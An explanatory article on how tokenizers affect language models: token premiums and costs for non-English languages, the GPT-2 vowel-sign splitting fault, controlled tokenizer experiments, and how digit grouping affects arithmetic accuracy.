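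**Bytes per character.** UTF-8 stores an English letter in one byte, a Greek, Cyrillic or Arabic letter in two, and a Chinese, Devanagari or Burmese character in three. A tokenizer that starts from bytes therefore begins with a longer sequence for these scripts, and needs more merges just to get back to one token per character. The premium can be written as a product:

premium = (bytes in the language ÷ bytes in English) × (English bytes per token ÷ the language's bytes per token)

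Petrov and colleagues isolate the first factor with their counts for ByT5, a Google model that reads raw bytes. It is 0.93 for Chinese, 1.60 for Arabic, 1.89 for Bulgarian and 3.51 for Burmese. Chinese is below 1 because it needs so few characters.

The Burmese premium of 11.7 under cl100k is much higher than its byte premium of 3.51, so most of it comes from missing merges. English gets about 4.9 bytes into each cl100k token, which means Burmese must get only about 1.5, or half a character. A tokenizer never produces more tokens than the text has bytes, so the byte count limits how high the premium can go for a neglected script. Santali under o200k is probably close to that limit. A sentence takes about 358 tokens, 13.72 times the English count, though the English version is only about 130 characters long.

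In Nepali's script, as in most scripts of South and Southeast Asia, every consonant has a built-in vowel, and writers add a sign to the consonant when they want a different one. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, classes these signs as marks, not letters. GPT-2's pre-tokenization rule treats a word as an unbroken run of letters, so it splits Nepali words at every vowel sign. The word *Nepālī* has six characters in this script, three of them vowel signs, and the rule splits it into six pieces.

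In *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) built a tokenizer for Nepali and English that used about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. They assumed the sample contained too little Nepali and added more twice, but the figure did not change.

The reason is simple once one looks at the rule. Merges never cross a cut, so a text always has at least as many tokens as pieces:

number of tokens ≥ number of pieces after pre-tokenization

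GPT-2's rule splits the Nepali test text into 4.67 pieces per word, and fertility (tokens per word) can't go below that, regardless of vocabulary size or the amount of Nepali training text. If the rule accepts marks as part of a word, the minimum drops to 1.14.

Regmi and colleagues then trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in this rule, each with 65,536 entries. On a sample that was half Nepali, the old rule gave 4.78 tokens per word and the corrected one gave 1.58. Varying the share of Nepali from 5% to 95% changed the number of tokens per word by 1.7% under the old rule and by 33.9% under the corrected one. English needed 2.1% more tokens per word under the corrected rule, because whole Nepali words took up vocabulary entries that English would otherwise have had.

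The same experiment worked for four other languages. Hindi went from 3.36 to 1.32 tokens per word and Malayalam from 7.48 to 2.11, and in every case the old rule left the tokenizer within 2.2% of its floor. The floor can be calculated without training anything, so the researchers checked 26 languages. All 17 with this type of script were affected, and Thai was the worst, with nine times as many pieces. Latin, Cyrillic, Korean and Chinese text was unaffected. Modern Arabic and Hebrew seem unaffected because writers normally leave out the vowel marks, but a fully marked sentence, as in scripture or a language textbook, breaks into more than six times as many pieces.

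The rule dates from 2019, and many developers have never revisited it. Hugging Face's tokenizer library applies GPT-2's pattern by default unless the developer switches it off. Regmi and colleagues found a letters-only rule in 63.3% of the most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that they could classify, and these accounted for 72.5% of downloads. Many of those models handle only English, where the rule does no harm, so the figures measure how common the fault is, not how many people it affects.

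OpenAI corrected the rule in o200k, which must be part of why Hindi and Malayalam improved so much. But a corrected rule is not enough by itself. DeepSeek-V3 also keeps vowel signs with their letters, yet it needs 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, compared with 2.32 for o200k. Regmi and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of Devanagari, the script of Nepali and Hindi, in DeepSeek-V3's training text.

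Many Indians already type their languages in Latin letters, which avoids most of these problems. Arimbur and colleagues compared the same strings in Latin and native scripts. Under cl100k, the Latin version takes a quarter to a half as many tokens as the native one. Newer tokenizers have mostly removed this advantage. Under o200k, the two versions take about the same number of tokens for most languages, and under Sarvam's newer tokenizer, the native script usually takes fewer.

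### What a premium of r costs

Suppose a text needs r times as many tokens in some language as in English. At the same price per token, a request with n tokens of input and m tokens of output in English then costs

r × (n × input price + m × output price)

or r times the English price. A context window of W tokens holds as much content as W ÷ r tokens of English.

The extra tokens also require more memory and computation. While generating text, a transformer stores vectors for every token so far in its attention cache, so the cache grows by a factor of r. When the model reads a prompt, each token attends to all the tokens before it, which takes about n²/2 comparisons for n tokens and r²n²/2 for rn tokens. The attention computation therefore grows by a factor of r², while computation in the rest of the network grows by a factor of r. The rest of the network accounts for most of the computation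 on short prompts, but attention's share increases as prompts get longer. Many recent models reduce this effect by limiting how far back some layers look.

Output is also slower, because the model generates one token at a time. At a constant speed per token, the same answer takes r times as long. Petrov and colleagues found that text in some languages took twice as long as English to process on RoBERTa, an older model that processes text but doesn't generate it.

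The table applies these formulas to the FLORES-200 sentences, tokenized with o200k. The premiums and the English average of 26.09 tokens per sentence come from Arimbur and colleagues. The bill is for their hypothetical customer-service bot, which handles 100,000 chats a month, each using 800 input and 400 output tokens in English. It uses GPT-5's list prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

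| | English | Hindi | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium (r) | 1 | 1.57 | 5.01 |
| Tokens per sentence | 26.1 | 41.0 | 130.7 |
| Tokens for all 2,009 sentences | 52,400 | 82,300 | 262,600 |
| Sentences that fit in 128,000 tokens | 4,906 | 3,125 | 979 |
| Attention cache for the same text | 1 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Attention computation for the same text | 1 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Time to write ten sentences at 50 tokens a second | 5 s | 8 s | 26 s |
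| Monthly bill for the bot | $500 | $785 | $2,505 |

The whole collection fits into a 128,000-token window more than twice over in English. In Odia, less than half of it fits.

The gap between real bills would probably be smaller. Companies often write a bot's instructions in English whatever language the customer uses, and the cost of those instructions doesn't grow with r. If each chat also carried 2,000 tokens of English instructions, every bill would rise by $250, and Odia would cost 3.7 times as much as English instead of 5. The choice of model can affect the bill more than the premium does. For the same bot, Arimbur and colleagues estimate 56,600 rupees a month in English on GPT-4o and 5,100 rupees in Odia on Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model. They did not compare the quality of the answers.

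Long conversations can push the surcharge above r. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. Serval simulated an assistant that adds text equal to 5,000 tokens in English at each turn and resends the full history, with a premium of 1.41 for French. The French conversation crosses the threshold at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those points, each French turn costs 2.8 times as much as the English one. The gap between the total bills peaks with French 112% higher and shrinks to 51% by turn 80. The simulation leaves out prompt caching, a discount for text the model has already processed, which would lower both bills.

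### Opus 4.7 and the price of English

Anthropic's tokenizer change in April 2026 raised the cost of processing the same text by splitting it into more tokens, while the price stayed at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Anthropic announced that a text would use 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, and its later migration guide gives an increase of roughly 30%, depending on the content.

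Users almost immediately found increases above the announced range. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) ran the system prompt of Opus 4.7 (Anthropic's standing instructions to the model) through Anthropic's token counting service. The count rose from 5,039 tokens to 7,335, or 46%, while the count for a 30-page PDF rose by only 8%. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports that developer Abhishek Ray measured 32.5% more tokens on average for material from real coding sessions and 47% more for technical documentation. The announced ceiling of 1.35 times was therefore too low for some content, but single texts like these can't establish an average.

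OpenRouter has enough requests to calculate an average, but its figures have different problems. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville looked at more than a million requests from customers who had mainly used Opus 4.6 and then switched to 4.7. For each request, OpenRouter had Anthropic's token count and its own count, which depends only on the characters in the text. The ratio of Anthropic's count to OpenRouter's rose by 32 to 45% after the switch, with the largest increases on short prompts.

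Actual costs rose less, by 12 to 27% for prompts of more than 2,000 tokens. In very long prompts, the model had already processed most of the extra tokens, and Anthropic bills those at a 90% discount. For shorter prompts, costs fell by 1.6% because the typical answer was 62% shorter than before.

Summerville did not run the same texts through both tokenizers, so a change in what customers sent could have shifted the ratio. The sample also includes only people who chose to switch, most of them programmers, and is not broken down by language. It is therefore of little use to a customer who writes prose in Polish and rarely repeats a prompt.

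A personal blog post, *opus 4.7* (2026), compares the old and new tokenizers on 53 languages and 12 types of data. Token counts rose by 31% for English prose and 22% for source code, but did not change for Russian, Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The author guesses that Anthropic removed long English tokens from the vocabulary, which would fit the 51% increase for programming names like *getUserByEmail*.

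If that is right, the premium of these languages fell by about a quarter (1 ÷ 1.31 = 0.76) only because English now takes more tokens. A language that had needed twice as many tokens as English would now need about 1.5 times as many. A context window of fixed size would hold as much Hindi as before but 24% less English prose.

Other measurements support the blog post's finding, which would be thin evidence alone. *M-GATE* reports 3.1 characters per token in English for Claude 4.7 and 4.8, against 4.2 to 4.8 for other models, and attributes the Claude models' low multipliers for other languages to this weaker English baseline. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compares Opus 4.8 with the median model on Wikipedia text in the EU's official languages. Opus needed 50% more tokens on average, with 92% more for German but only 11% more for Bulgarian, which uses Cyrillic. Latin-script languages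 other than English apparently also need more tokens with the new tokenizer. Serval found that the ratio of French to English tokens fell from about 1.57 on Claude Haiku 4.5, which has the old tokenizer, to 1.45 on the newer models. If the token count for English news text rose by 31%, the count for French must have risen by about 21%.

Serval's counts for the news sentences show that a premium can mislead when the English baseline changes. The counts come from the tokenizer shared by Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1. This is very probably the Opus 4.7 tokenizer, since Fable 5 uses that one.

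| Tokens for the same news text | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o200k | 51,900 | 70,500 | 65,300 |
| Current Claude models | 84,000 | 122,000 | 96,600 |
| Premium, o200k | 1 | 1.36 | 1.26 |
| Premium, Claude | 1 | 1.45 | 1.15 |

Chinese takes 48% more tokens on Claude than on OpenAI's models, even though its premium is lower on Claude. The premium is a language's token count divided by the same tokenizer's count for English, so a tokenizer that uses more tokens for English can have a lower premium. Arimbur and colleagues met the same problem with Sarvam-1, an earlier model whose tokenizer needs 17% more tokens than GPT-4o's for English. They report its Marathi premium as 1.07 relative to its own English count and 1.25 relative to GPT-4o's.

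Prices per token are also hard to compare between companies. For English news, a price of $5 per million Claude tokens is equivalent to about $8 per million o200k tokens, because the same text costs the same at either rate. Anthropic has since lowered its price, listing Opus 5.5 at less per token than Opus 5. A price cut like this lowers the bill by the same percentage in every language, so the ratios between languages don't change.

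## How much does the tokenizer change a model's performance in each language?

A high token count makes a language more expensive to use. We can't tell from released models whether the tokenizer also makes a model worse at that language, because the models differ in other ways too. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) points out that Qwen 3 and Llama 3 differ in training data, length of training and architecture as well as in their tokenizers. A gap between their scores in Turkish could come from any of these. Comparing a model with its successor has the same problem, since Alibaba changed both the architecture and the tokenizer in Qwen3.5.

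Researchers train sets of small models from scratch and vary only the tokenizer. In these experiments, the tokenizer measurably changes performance in every language. The effect is usually small, but it tends to be larger in languages with little training text.

### What a controlled comparison holds fixed

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models, the TokSuite models, each with a tokenizer from an existing model. The vocabularies range from 259 entries for ByT5, which works on raw bytes, to about 256,000 for Gemma 2 and XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta. All 14 have the same transformer layers, with about a billion parameters, and trained for 100,000 steps of about a million tokens each. The training text is 40% English and 15% each Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, with the documents in the same order for every model.

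Training starts from random numbers, and a different random start gives a slightly different model. To remove this source of variation, Altıntaş and colleagues combined the 14 vocabularies into one list and drew one random vector for each entry. Each model started with the vectors for its own tokens, so a token that several vocabularies share had the same starting vector in every model that used it.

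The models still differ in size because their embedding matrices grow with the vocabulary. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) gives total sizes from 1.3 billion to 2.3 billion parameters for the 14 models. Meister and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their study of 54 tokenizers by keeping every vocabulary close to 128,000 entries.

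### Equal tokens or equal text

A model whose tokenizer produces longer tokens trains on more text in the same number of steps. The TokSuite models all trained on the same number of tokens, which came to 100 GB of text with the ByT5 tokenizer and 477 GB with XGLM's. Giving every model the same text instead would make some train for many more steps than others.

Altıntaş and colleagues trained each model on the same number of tokens because most developers budget by tokens and because the length of training strongly affects performance. As a check, they retrained four models on the same text as the Llama 3.2 version. The table gives the share of simple questions that each model answered correctly.

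| Tokenizer | Text seen, equal tokens | Score, equal tokens | Tokens seen, equal text | Score, equal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 411 GB | 88% | 115 billion | 81% |
| Llama 3.2 | 452 GB | 87% | 105 billion | 87% |
| Gemma 2 | 471 GB | 86% | 100 billion | 81% |
| Comma | 279 GB | 84% | 170 billion | 86% |

When the models train on equal amounts of text, Comma (an open model with a 64,000-entry vocabulary) rises from last place to second, and Qwen 3 falls from first to joint last. Comma's rise makes sense because it trained on 62% more tokens than Llama. Qwen's fall is surprising because its retrained version had more text and more tokens than the original. Much of the reshuffling is probably random, since each set of questions has only 20 to 44 items and the order of the training text also changed slightly.

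Whether it is better to compare tokenizers on equal numbers of tokens or on equal text depends on what limits the developer. *Tokenizer ablations*, the page that accompanies the released models from Meister's work, treats the differing amounts of text as part of the effect under study. That is reasonable for a developer with a fixed computing budget, since each token takes roughly the same computation to process whichever tokenizer produced it. But a developer who has already collected all the available Tamil text can't get more by changing the tokenizer, so equal text is the fairer test. The choice rarely changes the outcome. When Meister and colleagues retrained models on equal numbers of bytes, one of their 25 direct comparisons reversed.

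### Differences across 54 tokenizers

Meister and colleagues trained 123 models. The main comparison uses one model of 1.27 billion parameters for each of the 54 tokenizers. The others are smaller models, repeats and variants that served as checks. The training text covers 31 languages unevenly. English makes up 37% of it, Russian 18%, and Tamil less than 0.1% (17 MB of 25 GB).

Retraining models for five of the tokenizers from different random starts showed that a single language's BPB (bits per byte, where lower is better) typically varies by 0.0023 by chance. In each of the 31 languages, BPB varied more across the 54 tokenizers than it did by chance in that language. Chinese BPB varied most across tokenizers, with a standard deviation of 0.062, followed by Bengali and Korean.

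These differences are small compared with the differences between languages. Language identity explains 99.4% of the variance in BPB, and the tokenizer and chance together account for the other 0.6%. Measured by standard deviation, the variation within a language is about 8% as large as the variation between languages (√(0.6 ÷ 99.4) ≈ 0.08).

Part of the 99.4% comes from how computers store text, rather than from models being better at some languages than at others. The same test sentences average 124 bytes in Chinese, 159 in German and 356 in Bengali. If a model needed the same number of bits to encode a sentence in each language, its BPB in Bengali would still be about a third of its BPB in Chinese.

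It is more useful to compare the tokenizer's effect with the effect of extra training text. Using longer training runs and retrained models, Meister and colleagues estimated that doubling the text lowers average BPB by between 0.013 and 0.028. The next table shows how much the average over the 31 languages changed when they changed one thing about the tokenizer. Changes smaller than about 0.003 could be due to chance.

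| Change to the tokenizer | Change in average BPB |
|---|---|
| Sample contains only English | +0.039 |
| Unigram instead of BPE | +0.032 |
| Sample covers only the 6 largest languages | +0.020 |
| Sample contains much more code | +0.019 |
| SuperBPE instead of BPE | +0.013 |
| Sample covers only the 21 largest languages | +0.012 |
| Every punctuation mark split off | +0.005 |
| GPT-2's splitting rules instead of GPT-4o's | −0.002 |

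An English-only sample therefore lowers performance by more than doubling the training text would raise it. The result for Unigram is less certain, because Meister and colleagues used software whose version of Unigram is known to perform worse than the original.

The last row is surprising because GPT-2's rules break words at every vowel sign in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Thai. But those are only four of the 31 languages, so performance in them could drop considerably without changing the average much.

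### Which languages depend most on the tokenizer

Performance tended to vary more across tokenizers in languages with less model-training text. The rank correlation between a language's share of the training text and its variation in BPB is −0.52, where −1 would mean exactly reversed order. Without Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words, it is −0.69. Chinese is the main exception, because it varied most despite having the sixth-largest share. Measured in bits per sentence, Chinese has the third-largest variation, behind Bengali and Tamil.

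It is unclear whether having little text causes a language's performance to vary more between tokenizers. Most of the languages with little text in this study also use non-Latin scripts, and script alone explains 17% of the differences in variation, compared with 8% for share of the text. Repeated runs from different random starts also varied more in languages with little text, so part of the pattern may be due to chance.

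Meister and colleagues also tested what happens when the sample used to build a tokenizer leaves a language out. They built four tokenizers from samples covering English only, the 6 largest languages, the 21 largest and all 31, and then trained every model on text in all 31 languages. This is much like adding languages to a new model but keeping an old tokenizer.

Leaving a language out raised its BPB in every case. The increase was 0.264 for Chinese, 0.088 for Korean, and about 0.026 on average for the 25 languages outside the largest six. It tended to be larger for languages with less training text, but that correlation (−0.33) is not statistically significant across all 31 languages. The correlation is stronger (−0.63) and significant among the 15 languages that exactly two of the four samples leave out.

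Missing vocabulary entries explain only part of the penalty. Narrow samples raised BPB in general, and an excluded language splits into more tokens, so its model trained on less text before the token budget ran out, typically 18% less. By the estimates above, losing that much text raises BPB by less than 0.01, although those estimates describe an average language and may be too low for one with very little text.

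Replacing the 6-language sample with the 31-language sample improved BPB in 30 of the 31 languages, and the change in English was within chance variation.

No tokenizer was best in every language, and 16 of the 54 came first in at least one. On average, the rankings for two languages put a pair of tokenizers in the same order about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. (Meister and colleagues report this as a mean Kendall correlation of 0.418.) The Ukrainian ranking matched the others least on the translated test sentences, but its agreement was much closer to normal on web text, so those particular sentences may be the cause.

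The tokenizer with the best average, a BPE tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits, was still a good compromise, ranking 11th or better in each of the ten languages with the least training text. The ranking matters less in languages with a lot of text, because the tokenizers perform more similarly there.

### More vocabulary made Tamil worse

Meister and colleagues tried two ways of giving some languages a larger share of the tokenizer's sample, and both made the model perform worse in those languages. If leaving a language out hurts it, we would expect a larger share to help, because more of its words would become single tokens and its text would need fewer tokens.

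The researchers first gave the 30 languages other than English equal shares of the sample, for five tokenizer designs. In all five, average bits per byte (BPB) rose by 0.003 to 0.018 for the 15 languages that had gained most from the change.

Then they reversed the usual allocation, giving the largest shares of the tokenizer's sample to the languages with the least model-training text. Tamil, which got the largest share, needed 62% fewer tokens for its text, but its BPB rose by 0.267, about as much as the penalty for leaving Chinese out altogether. Two tokenizers with the same shares assigned to languages at random also raised average BPB, but did not especially hurt the languages with little training text.

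These models saw their training text two to three times. When Meister and colleagues repeated the experiment with enough text to use each document only once, the damage was smaller:

| Change in BPB with the reversed allocation | Repeated text | Each document used once |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | +0.267 | +0.139 |
| Bengali | +0.262 | +0.100 |
| Korean | +0.047 | −0.009 |
| Average of 31 languages | +0.026 | +0.012 |

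The proposed explanation is overfitting. Long Tamil tokens are specific, so each one occurs in few contexts. A model trained on those few contexts several times may memorize them and predict badly when the token appears in a new one. The 17 MB of Tamil in the training text is only about six million characters, so each of the many tokens has few examples.

Their own checks suggest that poorly learned tokens are only part of the problem. The resulting losses should be concentrated on rare tokens, which could account for at most 14% of the rise. Tamil tokens that appeared at most 100 times in training were about twice as hard to predict, per byte, as equally long tokens that appeared more than 1,000 times. But even tokens that exist in both vocabularies, and that occurred about equally often in training, took 61% more bits to predict under the reversed allocation, so the model seems to have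 become worse at Tamil in general.

Another possible cause is that fewer tokens per text also means fewer Tamil training examples. Meister and colleagues raised the share of Tamil text until the model saw as many Tamil tokens as the original had, which removed about a third of the rise. They have not isolated the cause of the rest, and half of the original rise remains even when no document repeats.

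Models also did worse in languages they never trained on when the tokenizer included vocabulary for those languages. Four tokenizers trained on samples from a much larger pool of languages, while the models still trained on the same 31. In 183 other languages, average BPB was 0.20 to 0.42 higher than with comparable tokenizers trained only on the 31. A developer who reuses a broad multilingual tokenizer for a narrower model might therefore get worse results in the languages the model leaves out, although few people would choose such a model for those languages.

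So a lower tokenization premium can come with a worse model. Meister and colleagues tested one training setup, so they don't claim that extra vocabulary always hurts. They recommend starting with shares proportional to each language's available text and testing any departure from them.

### How much benchmark scores change

BPB measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it answers questions. Most of the question benchmarks that Meister and colleagues tried were too hard for models of this size, which scored close to guessing. Lopardo and colleagues ran a much broader evaluation, testing 159 models in nine languages on 48 benchmarks. They used three sets of models, and the architecture is the same within each set.

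| Set of models | Size | Languages | Gap between best and worst average score | Largest gap on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokSuite | about 1 billion, without embeddings | 5 | 4.5 points (3.4 to 8.0 by language) | 46 points |
| Schmidt and colleagues' 2024 models | 350 million | English | 5.0 points | 28 points |
| Lopardo and colleagues' own models | 130 and 350 million | 5 | 1.7 to 3.8 points by language | not given |

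The 46-point gap comes from a test of analogies, where the weakest TokSuite model scored 36% and the strongest 82%. It is the largest gap across many benchmarks and 14 very different tokenizers, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect. Even the average gaps compare the best model with the worst, so the gap between two modern multilingual tokenizers is probably smaller.

Vocabulary size might explain some of these gaps, because a larger vocabulary also gives the model more parameters. Among the TokSuite models, larger vocabularies went with better scores, but this was statistically significant only in Italian. XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma all have around 250,000 entries but are spread across the ranking. Lopardo and colleagues also found no other tokenizer property that reliably predicts scores.

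The TokSuite questions allow a rough comparison between the effects of tokenizer choice and model size. Altıntaş and colleagues used the Llama 3.2 tokenizer to train models of three sizes, which answered 78% of the questions correctly at 300 million parameters, 87% at 1 billion and 93% at 7 billion. At 1 billion parameters, models with 12 of the 14 tokenizers scored between 83% and 88%. The exceptions were ByT5, at 80%, and TokenMonster, an unusual design with an English-only vocabulary, at 76%. On these easy questions, the choice among the 12 more conventional tokenizers mattered less than a sevenfold change in model size.

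### What one vocabulary entry does

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) directly measured the effect of a single vocabulary entry, which comparing whole tokenizers does not show. For example, one vocabulary might contain *hello* as a single token while another has to build it from *he* and *llo*. The paper measured how much this difference changes the probability that the trained model gives to the letters *hello*.

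Lesci and colleagues measured the effect of including a token in the vocabulary by comparing tokens just inside and just outside the size limit. BPE adds tokens in a fixed order and stops at a size that the developer chose more or less arbitrarily. With a limit of 32,000, the last few tokens added are almost the same kind of text as the first few left out, so any sudden drop in the model's predictions at the limit must come from membership in the vocabulary. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. Comparing all the words inside the vocabulary with all those outside it would be misleading, because the words inside are more common, and training a new model for every missing word would cost far too much.

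In models with fewer than 100 million parameters, a string was up to 17 times as probable when it had its own token. In models with 850 million parameters, it was about 2.7 times as probable, a difference of about 1 nat.

Lesci and colleagues also prove that the effect would be zero in a perfect model. Such a model would give *hello* its true probability whether the tokenizer kept it whole or split it, because the probabilities of *he* and then *llo* would multiply to the same number. The effect therefore comes from imperfect learning, yet they found that it grew during training.

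This can be true even though extra entries made predictions worse for Tamil, because Lesci and colleagues estimated the effect of one entry while the rest of the vocabulary stayed the same, and only for tokens near the limit. The reversed allocation changed a large part of the vocabulary at once, for a language with very little text. The gains from single entries also can't simply be added together, because the probabilities of all possible continuations must sum to 1, so making *hello* more probable makes something else less probable.

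### What is unknown about frontier models

These experiments are all much smaller than the training runs behind leading commercial models. Meister and colleagues trained on 9.2 billion tokens and Altıntaş and colleagues on about 105 billion, while OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models on trillions. The largest model in these studies, the 7-billion-parameter TokSuite model, was trained with only one tokenizer, so it can't be used to test whether the gaps between tokenizers shrink as models grow.

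The tokenizer's effect on performance may shrink as models and training budgets grow. The effect of a single vocabulary entry was much smaller at 850 million parameters than in the smallest models. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) compares models that work on single characters with models that work on single bytes, and finds that the gap in loss between them narrows as the training budget grows. The paper attributes the large gap at small budgets to the embedding layer, which makes up a larger share of a small model. But characters and bytes are both very fine ways of splitting text, so the result may not carry over to two ordinary vocabularies of 128,000 and 200,000 entries.

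The ranking of the tokenizers may be more stable than the size of the gaps between them. Meister and colleagues trained models of several sizes with 17 of their tokenizers, and about 87% of pairs of tokenizers ranked in the same order at 0.22 billion parameters as at 1.27 billion. Doubling the number of training tokens also barely changed the average ranking.

The Tamil result is the hardest to extend to larger models, because it seems to depend on how little Tamil text there was. A language that made up 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token training run would have 10 billion tokens, more than Meister's models were trained on in all languages combined. Extra vocabulary might well help Tamil with that much text. If only a few megabytes of text exist in a language, a larger training run can only repeat that text more often, which made the damage worse in these experiments.

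## Which particular skills depend on how text is split?

Averages over many benchmarks can hide a tokenizer's large effect on one skill. Adding requires the value of each digit, spelling requires the letters, and the meaning of a line of Python can depend on the number of spaces before it. A tokenizer may merge digits, letters or spaces into larger tokens, and the model then has to learn what those tokens contain.

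### Arithmetic

Tokenizers split long numbers in three main ways. The table shows the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, with spaces between tokens.

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 8 3 0 2 0 8 0 | 3 5 2 9 4 5 6 | 1 1 8 3 1 5 3 6 | Qwen, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 |
| Threes from the left | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 | GPT-4 to GPT-5, gpt-oss, Llama 3, probably Claude |
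| Threes from the right | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 | Trinity Large |

When numbers are split into groups of three digits from the right, each token of a sum is the total of the two tokens in the same position, plus any carry. For example, 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 can be added as 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11, which gives 11,831,536. Splitting numbers into single digits aligns them in the same way but takes more than twice as many tokens.

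Splitting the digits into threes from the left misaligns the tokens here, because the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added. The tokens would line up if the answer had seven digits. To write the answer's second token, 315, the model has to add 020, 294 and a carry. The 020 combines the last digit of 830 with the first two of 208, and the 294 likewise comes from 352 and 945. The carry comes from 80 + 56, and each of those numbers also spans two tokens.

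Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, measured how much this lowers accuracy in the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's service accepts only text, so they wrote the numbers with commas to force the digits to be grouped from the right. They tested 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in each prompt. Commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

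Dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked about as well as commas, so the gain probably did not come from familiarity with commas in large numbers. Separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help, so the extra steps of computation that added tokens give a model probably do not explain the gain either.

When GPT-3.5 added numbers written without commas, it got only 8.25% of answers right if the answer was longer than both numbers, but about 94% if it was as long as one of them. In nearly all the wrong answers to problems with longer answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, where the second token starts, was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference. When the examples showed the model how to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did almost as well as when the question already had them.

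Reading and writing numbers may pose different difficulties. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained very small models to add three-digit numbers, choosing separately how the question and the answer were split. They argue that the answer matters most, because a model that writes 578 as one token has to work out all three digits at once and gets no credit in training for two correct digits. Their training curves support this, but the accuracy of the best runs is less clear:

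| | Answer as single digits | Answer as one token |
|---|---|---|
| Question as single digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| Question as whole numbers | 98.6% | 85.3% |

In these runs, splitting the question helped about as much as splitting the answer. The models' internal activations fit the argument better than this result does. Just before the answer, all three digits could be read from the activations of models that wrote the answer as one token, but only the first digit could be read from those of models that wrote it one digit at a time.

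Baeumel and colleagues checked 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers.

### Does the effect survive in newer models?

OpenAI kept grouping digits from the left when it moved to o200k. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama models and gpt-oss also have a token for every number of up to three digits, while Qwen splits numbers into single digits. Anthropic does not publish its tokenizer, but *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1's token count rises by one for every three digits. The reverse-engineered Claude splitting rules that Meister and colleagues tested also group digits the way GPT-4o does.

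A few developers have acted on Singh and Strouse's result. Arcee, an American AI company, groups digits from the right in its Trinity Large model and cites their paper as the reason. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that the first version of the splitting rule unexpectedly took minutes to process some documents with very long strings of digits, so Arcee replaced it with three simpler steps. A splitting rule also only limits which tokens are possible and doesn't guarantee that the tokenizer will learn them. *TokEval* (2026) reports that when a Unigram tokenizer was trained with grouping from the right, the only digit tokens it learned were the ten single digits.

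Bie and colleagues at Google gave several models 100 addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except one that could run code. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate at lengths divisible by three, where its tokenizer leaves no shorter token at the end.

Many wrong answers were correct sums of misaligned numbers, as if someone adding on paper had written one number too far to the left. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, and the Gemini models by one. These shifts match the maximum number of digits in each model's tokens, so the tokenizer affects which mistakes a model makes. But these results don't show that single-digit tokens are better, because the models that use them misaligned numbers more often overall.

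Short calculations have become easy for language models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 98.5% of the time without writing out any steps. Models compensate with long reasoning on harder calculations. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested numbers with up to 15 significant digits and found that leading models needed 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single difficult calculation, such as a division or a standard deviation.

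More reasoning can also lower accuracy on easy problems. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested Gemini 3 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings on a wide range of number tasks. With the highest setting, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 85.0% on longer numbers but fell from 92.5% to 86.4% on shorter ones. The highest setting used 21 times as many tokens as the lowest.

Running code takes less compute and is more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution got nearly all of Bie's additions right, and failed only when it did not run the code or copied the result wrongly. Training and scale have largely compensated for the tokenizer on short sums. On long sums, models can avoid the problem by reasoning or using tools, but it returns when they have to answer directly.

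Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, rewrote 336 calculations in 20 non-Western sets of numerals, such as Devanagari and Thai. Average accuracy fell by 66 to 87%, depending on the model, although the same models could convert most of these numerals to Western digits almost perfectly. Accuracy was lower for calculations with more tokens per digit, but this was a minor factor. In the paper's regression, one more token per digit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.82, while switching to Bengali digits multiplies them by about 0.11. The training data probably contains too little arithmetic in these scripts. Listing the corresponding Western digits in the prompt helped most.

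### Spelling and counting letters

A token's number doesn't encode which letters the token contains. With the toy vocabulary from the first section, *lowest* reaches the model as 15 and 13, and the model has to learn from other text that token 15 contains an *o*. It can learn this because misspellings, capitals, hyphens and spelled-out names break the same word into smaller tokens, often in a context that makes clear which word it is.

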